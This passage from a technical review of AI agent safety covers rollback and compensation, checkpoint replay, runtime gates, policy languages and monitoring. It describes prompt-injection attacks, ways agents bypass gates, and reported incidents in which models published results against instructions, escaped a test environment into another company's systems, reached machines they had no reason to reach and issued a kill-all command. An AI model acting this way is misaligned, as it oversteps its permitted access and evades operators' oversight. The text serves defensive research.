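Chen and colleagues also prove that the severity score, as the other agents see it between transactions, never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. To make the first assumption more realistic, the system refuses actions that it cannot undo and replaces some destructive ones, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still not possible where an application has its own internal state or interacts with the outside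 world.

Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee doesn't protect the website's visitors while the faulty update is in place. The score is 30 during that time, and visitors experience the outage even though the other agents don't see it. The score also counts only alerts, broken guarantees and unhealthy machines. If an attempt deleted 4,000 customer records without setting off an alert, it would pass the test and the system would keep the change. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends safety properties that allow rollback of agents' actions, but it cites only the study by Chen and colleagues for this advice.

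### Compensating automatically

Unlike much cloud software, a hotel booking has no saved configuration to restore, so someone has to cancel it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies Garcia-Molina and Salem's saga pattern to groups of AI agents. For instance, if no train is available for a trip, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. It also keeps a log of completed steps outside the models' context.

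The log addresses a weakness in models, which can lose track of whether a step has happened and then can't compensate for it properly. In one test, a driver called Pat has already reached the airport when a traffic alert arrives at 1 p.m. When the model DeepSeek R1 was asked for a new schedule, it had Pat set off for the airport at 1:05.

But Chang and Geng tested only four planning problems, about a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner, and mostly presented worked examples instead of success rates. The problems involve rewriting timetables, so they don't show whether cancelling a real booking would work.

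Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, tested the same system on tasks where actions had consequences. The system's published code didn't run, so they repaired it, and its scores may partly reflect those repairs. Their own system, RAC, uses ordinary program code for recovery. It logs every tool call, and after an error it retries, looks for another tool and, if both fail, compensates for the logged steps in reverse order.

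On customer-service tasks whose instructions listed the possible failures, SagaLLM succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, about as often as RAC. A run could also count as a success if the system handed the customer over to a person without leaving anything to fix. The researchers then added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each one three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

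| Unexpected failure | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down briefly, and retrying works | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good, and the agent must stop cleanly | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the others | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

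Three runs are too few to rank the four systems. With GPT-5.4, none of them passed the flight problem even once. This is discouraging because cancelling two bookings after a third fails is about the simplest case of compensation.

Automatic compensation can also run far more often than it needs to. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on one SagaLLM run, the system made ten new plans and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping without success. The machines were simulated, so this wasted only computing time, but in a system serving real customers each compensation could have been a cancelled order or a refund.

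RAC has a different weakness. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need more work. It would be dangerous for the retailer, because permanent deletion has no compensating action. RAC would undo the agent's other steps and treat the deletion as having changed nothing.

### Restoring a checkpoint can repeat an action

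Many agent products save checkpoints so that an agent can continue after a crash. Wu and colleagues pointed out that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse the agent's outside effects. If the checkpoint was saved before the agent sent Maria Lopez a $500 refund, the agent may send her the refund again.

Banks and other services have a standard protection against repeated requests. Each request carries a unique reference, and if the same reference arrives twice, the service acts only once. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this works for ordinary programs, which resend exactly the same request. A restored agent writes its request again and may make up a new reference, in which case the bank treats it as a second, valid payment. In their experiment with a simulated bank, the agent repeated the action after all ten restores, while ten runs without a restore produced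 no duplicates.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore, which is more than ten trials with one model can show. But the problem also occurs outside their experiment. They searched public reports about 12 agent frameworks and found complaints of unwanted or repeated effects for every one, including emails sent twice and customers charged twice.

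Permission can come back in the same way. If a manager approves one deletion and the operator later restores a checkpoint from just after the approval, the agent again appears to have permission to delete something. In the same experiments, a server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

For repeated actions, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second AI model would compare each new call with the log. If the call matched an old one, the agent would get the old result without repeating the action. If it differed in substance, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They haven't built this yet, and the second model could misjudge whether two payments are the same. For refunds, a simpler precaution is to have the payment tool derive the reference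 from the order number instead of letting the model choose it.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together. It brings back earlier outputs and tool results from a log instead of generating them again, so the context still matches the environment. It can restore only the environment it controls, which wouldn't include a bank. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examines mismatches between context and environment and reports the result stated in its title. It also describes a useful check that restoring works, in which five restored copies and one uninterrupted run, all following the same script, must end in an identical state.

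An agent can repeat a payment even without a crash. If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through, and trying again may pay Maria twice. *UndoBench* (2026) tests such cases with 36 office workflows and 36 faults. It scores recovery separately from ordinary competence, and counts how many effects happened twice, never or exactly once. Checking only the final balance could miss errors, since a duplicate refund to one customer and a missing refund to another can add up to the right total.

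Whoever decides whether a restored agent may continue therefore needs a record of every call the agent has made, including those from before the restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) describes a checker that uses such a record to either find all the safe ways to continue or prove that there are none. The checker doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which after a restore would leave out Maria's refund.

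## What a runtime gate can enforce

A runtime gate decides whether a tool call takes effect, before the call can do any damage. Computer security researchers worked out what such a mechanism can guarantee long before AI agents existed. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms have a record of the program's past steps and can inspect the next one, but they have no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead.

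### Rules about a single run

Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Every forbidden run must have a point of no return. If $\Gamma$ is the set of allowed runs, then

$$\sigma\notin\Gamma\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\tau:\;\sigma[..i]\,\tau\notin\Gamma$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run $\sigma$, and $\tau$ is any continuation. So a forbidden run breaks the rule at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can make up for it.

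One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The retailer could similarly bar the agent from emailing outsiders once it has read the customer table. To enforce this, the gate only has to record whether the agent has read the table and block emails to outsiders if it has.

The rule "every customer whose account the agent merges eventually gets a notice" is not a safety property. However long the agent delays, it could still send the notice, so there is no step at which the gate should stop it. A gate that can add its own calls could send the notices itself, and such gates can enforce some rules that Schneider's gates can't.

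A runtime gate can't enforce some safety properties either. One example is a rule that no genuine customer stays hidden for more than an hour. A violation happens at a definite moment, but stopping the agent can't prevent it, because time keeps passing and a stopped agent can't unhide anyone. Basin and co-authors (2012) later refined Schneider's result by separating the events that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

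Even an enforceable rule needs a gate that sees every relevant step, can stop a step in time, and can't be altered by the agent. The rule must also cover everything its author intended. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a ban on sending works only if its definition of "send" includes them all.

### Consistency involves more than one run

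Suppose the agent hides row 4127, one of the two Maria Lopez records. On another day, with the same request and data, it hides row 4128 instead. The operator might have accepted either result, and the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two runs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave requirements like this their name. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of runs. If $T$ is the set of all runs that an agent can produce, one version of consistency is

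$$\forall t,t'\in T:\;\text{start}(t)=\text{start}(t')\Rightarrow\text{hidden}(t)=\text{hidden}(t')$$

where $\text{start}(t)$ is the request and the database at the beginning of run $t$, and $\text{hidden}(t)$ is the set of rows hidden by the end. This closely resembles one of their examples, observational determinism, which requires a system to look deterministic to a user who can't see its secrets.

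Success rates and calibration are even harder for a gate to control. They are like another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a limit on the mean response time over all runs. A slow run is fine if enough others are fast, so no single run can break the limit.

A gate can enforce a rule that applies to each run separately, such as "never hide the older of two matching rows". If rows 4127 and 4128 match and 4127 is older, the rule stops the agent from hiding 4127 on some runs and 4128 on others. But the gate can't make the agent hide 4128, so one run may hide it and another may leave both rows visible.

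The gate could also keep a log across runs and block any choice that contradicts an earlier one. In effect, this joins all the runs into one long run that the gate can monitor. But the first run's choice then binds all later runs, even if that choice was wrong.

### Reversibility depends on possible futures

Reversibility is a claim about what someone could still do. Computer scientists write it in a notation called computation tree logic as

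$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,s_0$$

A system can always return to its starting state $s_0$ if, on all paths ($\mathbf A$), at every point ($\mathbf G$), some path ($\mathbf E$) eventually ($\mathbf F$) reaches $s_0$. *Temporal logic, CTL* (Tripakis, 2019) uses this as an example of a property that is not about single sequences of events.

A short proof in Gordon's Cambridge lecture notes shows why, and we can adapt it to the customer database. Suppose row 4128 has been deleted. If there is a backup, an administrator may restore the row or may do nothing. If there is no backup, the row stays deleted. Everything that can happen without a backup can also happen with one, because the administrator may never restore the row. So any rule about single runs that holds for every run with a backup also holds for every run without one. But the deletion is reversible only if there is a backup, so no rule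 about single runs can be equivalent to "someone can always get the row back".

$s_0$ has to mean a state in which the agent's changes are gone and everyone else's are intact. It can't mean the whole starting database, because the retailer has to keep later orders. The formula also doesn't specify who can return the system to $s_0$ or how long they have to do it.

A gate can enforce a stricter substitute, which is to allow a call only if it has a verified undo. Suppose every allowed action $a_i$ has a working inverse. After any number of steps, someone can then get back by running the inverses, starting with the latest:

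$$a_1^{-1}\circ a_2^{-1}\circ\cdots\circ a_n^{-1}$$

"No call without a verified undo" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite step. The rule protects the operator only while the undo operations keep working. If the retailer deletes saved copies after 30 days, the protection ends then.

Schneider notes that a stricter rule may forbid runs that the original rule allowed and, at the extreme, may forbid every run. The retailer's gate might block a deletion that an administrator could easily have undone from last night's backup, because the gate has no record of the backup. It would also block a permanent deletion that a customer had asked for.

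The guarantee also depends on the gate having an accurate model of the tools. Suppose hiding a row causes the website to email the customer, but the tool's description omits this. The gate would apply its rule correctly and still allow an irreversible action.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the agent asks to delete row 4128 permanently. A gate built on Waghmare and Sufi's classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), could handle the request like this:

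1. It parses the call into a tool name and arguments, here "delete row" and "4128". This is harder if the agent's tool accepts any database command as text. A command that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data, so the first word isn't enough to show that the command is harmless.
2. It classifies the call. A registry lists a class for each tool, based on the tool's broadest effect, and narrower rules can lower the class for particular arguments. A deletion with no saved copy is R4.
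3. It checks the retailer's own policy. For example, the agent may be allowed to delete only rows on a list that the operator has approved. A deletion can be perfectly reversible and still be forbidden.
4. It saves the row, along with anything else that would disappear with it, such as the order history. If the save succeeds and the agent has permission to write the data back, the call can count as R1 (restorable). If the save fails, the call stays R4.
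5. It either sends the call to a person or lets it run. Waghmare and Sufi's software by default asks about R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to whatever other permission rules are in force.
6. It logs the call, its class, the rule that decided the matter, the person's answer and the location of the saved copy.

Their software can require confirmation that a copy exists, but the retailer has to make the copy and provide the restore command. A copy can't lower the class of a call that discloses information, because restoring a file doesn't undo the disclosure.

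### Rules that block, and rules that permit

Someone has to write the policy in a form that software can check. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this purpose. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. A rule for the retailer might be:

```
rule @inspect_delete
trigger delete_row
check !has_saved_copy
enforce user_inspection
end
```

If the agent is about to delete a row with no saved copy, the software prompts the user. It could instead stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider.

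Wang and colleagues tested the language on a simulated household robot. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the tasks in each of ten hazardous categories. With rules, it carried out none of them, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the perfect score shows that the language can express suitable rules, which is easier than thinking of every risk in advance. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules, about 96% of the cases the rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

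The researchers also gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky request. It prepared 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them for inspection. The researchers judged 58 of those harmless and let them run, which is a fair number of unnecessary inspections for a test in which every request was meant to be risky.

In AgentSpec, a call runs unless a rule catches it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and blocks every call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. These changes create an opening for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read. An attacker could type "also delete all other customers" into an address field, and the model might add a rule that allows the deletion.

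Progent therefore checks every proposed change with a program that can settle such logical questions exactly. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, however badly the model has been fooled. But this doesn't guarantee that the permissions were right to begin with. If the first policy lets the agent hide any row, the agent can hide the wrong Maria Lopez's row without violating the policy.

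Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data of banking, messaging, travel and office agents. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. The researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user, so the proven guarantee can't explain the result, which came from the model writing sensible policies. A careful user could have refused bad expansions and would have had few to review, since only 6% of the changes needed approval.

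*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns an organisation's written policy into rules and checks them before use. It blocked nearly all the AgentDojo attacks on two models. A malicious calendar event got through with both models because one rule was weaker than the policy sentence it came from. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy didn't forbid. The benchmark's score also missed some damage. With the gate in place, one of the models still carried out deletions the attacker had ordered in nine office tasks, and some injected payments went to payees the user already knew.

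### Rules that depend on earlier steps

An agent that may read the customer table and may send email has everything it needs to leak the table. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules should therefore apply to the whole sequence of actions. They define a policy as a function

$$\pi_j(A,P_i,s^*,\Sigma)\in[0,1]$$

which gives the probability that a proposed action $s^*$ breaks rule $j$. It depends on the agent $A$, the steps so far $P_i$, and facts shared between agents $\Sigma$. An ordinary list of permissions is the special case that looks only at the agent and the type of action. It treats an email the same whether or not the agent has just read the customer table.

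The shared facts matter when several agents work together. One agent at a bank might read about a pending deal while another handles trades. Neither breaks a rule alone, but a message between them could, and a gate that follows only one agent would miss it.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules into one score,

$$v=1-\prod_j(1-\pi_j)$$

and call it the probability of breaking at least one rule. That is correct only if the rules are independent. If two rules each give 0.5 for the same reason, the true probability may be 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75.

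One of their sample rules also has a gap. It blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in the run. If a manager approves one email at step 3, the rule allows every external action that follows. The rule should tie each approval to a particular call.

The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but its main point about sequences is sound. Most rules about sequences require the gate to store only a few facts, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, and Schneider's rule about files requires only one.

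### Searching for an undo before acting

*POLAR*, by Kang and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to enforce reversibility. Before each call that changes data, its gate searches a hand-written list of undo steps for a sequence that would reverse the call. The gate blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence, or if the weakest step in the sequence scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five did worse on retail tasks, where the score of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

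The log of 1,745 blocked decisions helps explain the losses. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gate blocked 150 attempts to process the return of a delivered order. A return scored 0 because it has effects outside the database, but shops process returns routinely, and customers would be unhappy with an agent that refused every return because it can't be undone.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with checking for undo steps. In a separate test with the model Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues removed most of the undo steps, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking nearly every change may have worked this well because the correct outcome of some airline tasks is to change nothing.

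The gate finds a plausible undo sequence, but it never runs that sequence or simulates the state that the call would produce. Someone would still have to test the sequence as described for files and databases.

### A replay of 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi compared several gates on recordings of earlier AgentDojo and τ²-bench runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The recordings included 1,209 ordinary runs and 949 with injected instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of the injected runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

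The simplest gate pauses for approval whenever a call writes data. The "session guard" also accounts for earlier steps. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send information out counts as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

| Rule for pausing | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no pause, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
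| High-severity calls only | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Every write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard, web reads count as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The session guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule, with nine more pauses, but all 11 depended on treating web reads as possible leaks. Fetching a page can leak data because an agent can put a customer's details in the web address it requests. When the researchers treated web reads as harmless, the session guard caught 18 attack actions, the same number as the simple rule. The result is therefore mainly about web reads, and a simple rule that paused for them might have caught the same attacks.

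Every gate in the table would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. With the session guard, about 85% of the successful ordinary runs would have paused at least once. The replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a pause, because the recorded runs were never paused.

Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy of a file before the agent added text to it, so that the call could run without approval. This removed 15 pauses, 14 of them in runs with injected instructions. All 15 files could be restored exactly, so it was right to classify the calls as reversible. Still, an operator may want to hear about an attacker's change even if it is easy to undo.

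### Labels that disagree

All these gates require information about what each tool does. Many tools already have labels, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or interacting with the outside world. Under the standard, these labels should not be trusted unless they come from a trustworthy source.

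Waghmare and Sufi translated the developers' labels into their own classes and compared them with their registry. The two disagreed on 118 of 481 tools, with the developers' labels giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. For 61 tools, whether a person has to approve the call would depend on which source is used. Only the registry would require approval for 20 of these, and only the developers' labels would for the other 41.

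Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had developer labels that translated to "no effect". If the registry is right about those tools, a gate that relied on the developers' labels would let the agent use them freely. But the registry may be wrong, since Sufi's later ratings matched the registry's labels for only about half of the tools in a sample. The developers' labels also have no way to mark an action as compensable.

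In 738 checks, the software gave every call the class that its rules specified. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show that the software follows its rules but not whether the rules describe the tools correctly.

### Facts that change before the call runs

A gate may approve a deletion because Maria Lopez has never ordered anything, but she may place her first order a moment later. The simplest protection is to block the call if anything has changed since the agent last looked. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often such guards block safe actions.

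They defined 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or deleting a file that nothing refers to. Just before each operation, a second program changed something. Some changes made the operation unsafe and some made no difference. They compared three guards:

| Guard | Blocks if | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
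| Version | The record in question has changed | 80% |
| Condition | The facts that make the action safe no longer hold | 0% |

None of the three allowed an unsafe write in the cases their rules covered. With no guard, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. The figure was the same when a program checked the facts and then wrote in a separate step, because the researchers timed the facts to change between the check and the write. To prevent this, the check has to be part of the write.

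The condition guard seems best, but it depends on someone listing the right conditions. When the researchers added five hazards that weren't on the lists, the condition guard let all five through. The cruder guards blocked the three that changed the record in question but missed the two that changed a different table.

The retailer has this problem because Maria's order creates a row in the orders table and may leave her customer record untouched, so a guard that checks only her record would miss the order. Adding "and she has no orders" to the deletion command is not quite enough. In a similar test with 100 trials, such a check failed every time the other program was still writing. It worked every time once both programs had to lock the same record before proceeding, which added a delay of about 0.2 milliseconds. The retailer would have to change its order-taking software as well as its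 agent so that a deletion waits for any order in progress.

A version guard should use the version number recorded by the software that served the data. In tests where the guard relied instead on the number the model had copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. Phi-4-mini, a small model, got the number wrong in 44% of its requests, and the wrong number sometimes happened to match the new version.

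The wording of a refusal also affects whether the agent retries an unsafe write. When the gate returned only a notice that the version had changed, and the agent then read an outdated copy, it retried the unsafe write after 48% of the blocks. When the notice included the failed condition and the current value, the retry rate fell to 1.6%. These were small open models, and a stronger one would probably need less explanation.

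### Wrong blocks and too many questions

A strict rule can do more harm than good when a model already resists attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gate that allows payments only to known payees. Two models from 2026 resisted all of the benchmark's attacks without the gate, so it prevented no successful attacks, although it did block seven calls that the attacker wanted. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. The test was small, and an operator might still want the gate as protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

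Asking a person instead of blocking avoids some of these losses, but people have limited patience. Approving 4,000 hidden rows one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take the operator about 11 hours, and most people would be clicking "yes" without reading long before the end. Kaptein and colleagues raise the same worry about reviewers with too much context and too little time. They add that a reviewer may approve a step that looks harmless when an earlier step was already a violation.

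The studies here provide little evidence of how well people would answer a gate's questions. Waghmare and Sufi counted pauses without testing anyone's answers, and Shi and colleagues assumed a user who always says yes. The number of questions is therefore only a rough guide to how much protection they give.

Predictability can reduce the number of approvals needed. If the operator's rule is to hide the newer of any two rows with the same email address, they can list the affected rows beforehand, then check and approve the list once. The gate then blocks every call except those that hide a listed row. If the request is just "remove the duplicates", nobody can write that list in advance, and the operator has to judge each case as it comes.

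### Calls that go around the gate

A gate has no effect on actions that don't pass through it. If the retailer's agent can run its own code, it could write a script that connects directly to the mail server, bypassing the email tool that the gate controls. Kaptein and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on the agent staying within the governed environment, and they list self-modifying agents as an open problem. They also distinguish agents that have to go through the gate from agents that are merely instructed to consult it, which can skip the check.

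*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves enforcement into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent runs in a closed compartment with one channel for each function its task requires. If it calls any other function, the kernel blocks the call, whether or not the model was tricked into making it. This is a much stronger barrier than a check inside the agent's own program. But the researchers chose the permitted functions from the benchmark's reference solutions, and an operator who says "remove the duplicates" has no such solution to consult. The kernel also can't stop the agent from misusing a permitted function, for example by hiding the wrong row.

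The retailer can get some of the same benefit from its database. If the agent's account has no permission to delete rows, no script it writes can delete them through that account. This is cruder than a rule about saved copies, but it covers routes that nobody thought of. It would not cover a scheduled job that deletes hidden rows every Sunday night. The gate would let the agent hide rows because hiding is reversible, and the job would then make the result permanent.

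A company that uses an agent hosted by someone else may have no place to put a gate and may get only a log of what the agent did. The company can check that log against the same rules, but only after the calls have run.

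## What monitoring can detect, and when

An operator who checks an agent's log after the calls have run can't prevent the first mistake, but may be able to limit the damage. A monitor can help if its alarm comes while someone can still undo the mistake.

### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can be a simple rule, such as an alarm that goes off at more than 40 deletions a minute, but it is often another language model that reads what the agent is doing. A monitor's strengths depend on what it reads.

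| What the monitor reads | What it could notice in the customer clean-up | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | A command that deletes the whole table | 4,000 separate deletions that each look normal |
| The whole run so far | The agent has deleted ten times as many rows as it found duplicates | A wrong choice between two similar rows |
| Written reasoning | "These may be different people, but I'll merge them" | A guess that the agent never writes down |
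| Internal activity | Signs of doubt that don't appear in the text | Patterns that the detector's makers didn't train it to find |

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that many models produce before they answer or call a tool. A model's internal activity is the set of numbers, called activations, that it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a small program called a probe to recognise a pattern in those numbers.

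Developers can combine these sources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on internal activity as the first layer of its internal system, followed by a model that reviews the agent, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. Checks that use few resources can then run on everything, and more demanding ones only on suspicious cases. But each layer takes time, and if the later ones examine only what the first one flags, they can't catch what it misses.

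### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between an action and the alarm about it. An alarm can prevent lasting harm only if

$$t_{\text{alarm}}+t_{\text{response}}<t_{\text{permanent}}$$

where $t_{\text{alarm}}$ is the time of the alarm, $t_{\text{response}}$ is how long a person or program takes to act on it, and $t_{\text{permanent}}$ is the moment after which nobody can undo the effect.

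When an agent deletes a row that has no backup, the deletion becomes irreversible as soon as the database runs the command. A monitor can prevent the loss only if the call has to wait for its check, which makes the monitor part of a runtime gate. If the agent only hides the row, and a scheduled job deletes hidden rows on Sunday night, an alarm on Friday leaves until then to fix the mistake. Speed also matters when an agent repeats a mistake. An agent that permanently deletes two rows a second can destroy 600 before a monitor that checks every five minutes raises its first alarm. If the database kept deleted rows for a week, the same monitor would be fast enough, because the rows could still be restored.

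Similarly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's own use of its models. It also describes monitoring after the fact separately from interventions that block an action.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an effect that became permanent within a short time. OpenAI had told a model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same competition had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The harm was mild, but closing the post could not undo the disclosure. The model had spent about an hour finding a way to publish, so a monitor that followed the whole run would have had time to stop it.

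An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a passage of OpenAI's technical report quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the breach, but it wasn't running at the time. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

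### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 calls, of which 8,000 are irreversible, and eight of the irreversible calls are wrong. The number of errors is invented, but the share of irreversible calls, 0.8%, is close to a figure measured in practice.

A monitor that catches 90% of wrong calls will catch an average of 7.2 out of eight, whether it checks them before or after they take effect. If it holds every irreversible call until it has checked it, and the operator stops the ones it correctly flags, an average of 0.8 wrong calls take effect. If it checks the calls afterwards, all eight take effect, and the operator gets reports on about seven of them.

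Now suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 7,992 irreversible calls. That adds about 80 alarms, so the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{7.2}{7.2+79.9}\approx 8\%$$

The monitor is still useful because about one in 12 of the calls that set off an alarm is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 of all irreversible calls. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take a reviewer a little over seven hours for the million calls, whereas reviewing all 8,000 irreversible calls at that pace would take 667 hours. But if a reviewer tired of false alarms wrongly dismisses one in five real alarms, 2.2 wrong calls take effect instead of 0.8.

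To make half the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09% while still catching as many errors. Applying the monitor to the other 992,000 calls at the original 1% rate would add 9,920 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would then concern a wrong irreversible call. So it helps a lot to know which calls are irreversible, although the labels for tools often conflict on this point.

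### From single actions to whole runs

OpenAI describes a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. The existing controls checked each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and sending sensitive ones for approval.

In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved of the outcome. The model stated its purpose in its comments and reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole run could have found the evidence.

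After several incidents, OpenAI paused access and built such a monitor. It reviews the run in progress for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also gave users a better view of long sessions. After finding that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, it trained the model to remember them for longer. Any improvement in behaviour since then may therefore be partly due to the training.

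To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gives no counts, so readers can't calculate a detection rate. OpenAI also notes that the model may not misbehave again in a replay, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environment. A replay without an alarm may therefore mean that the monitor missed something or that there was nothing to catch.

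OpenAI describes three of the misses:

- The model started a coding session with fewer restrictions than it needed.
- It connected to other running machines under the same user's control without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to colleagues.
- It issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on one machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

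The third miss is hard to accept as minor, because the command would have done damage if it hadn't timed out. If the retailer's agent did the same on a server that was taking orders, and the command worked, customers could lose orders they were halfway through placing. A severity rating for a monitor's misses should account for what the missed action could have done.

OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious, and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In September, it extended monitoring to all tool use by outside customers of its GPT-6 Astra model, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Monitoring whole runs can take a lot of compute because runs get long. A monitor that rereads everything after each call would read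 20,100 steps during a run of 200 calls, unless it can save and reuse its earlier work.

### Guardrails that learn from outcomes

Even a monitor that reads the whole run may raise the alarm too late if it recognises only harm that has already happened. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail to predict when harm is about to become unavoidable. They define the safety value of a situation $z$ as

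$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

where $\ell(s_t)$ measures how far the world is from failure at time $t$ and is negative once failure has occurred. The maximum is over every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow. $V$ is therefore the smallest margin the agent will have if it does its best from now on. If $V$ is negative, failure is already unavoidable.

One of the paper's test runs shows how this differs from an ordinary check. A shopping agent has a cart of seven items costing $469.89 and a budget of $50, and it can remove five items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts. The agent, a Llama model with no guardrail, first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have brought the total down to $31.46. It then removed one that cost $14.47. This third removal made it impossible to meet the budget, because the lowest total the agent could reach with its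 two remaining removals was $50.99. It checked out at $118.98. A monitor that checked only the final total would not have raised the alarm until after the fifth removal.

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, has a monitor that estimates the safety value and a fallback policy that supplies a safer action when the value is too low. They trained both together in simulators, using a small language model and actual outcomes such as collisions. The first test was to steer a simulated car past obstacles using only a text description of the scene.

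| Method | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact access to the car's position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
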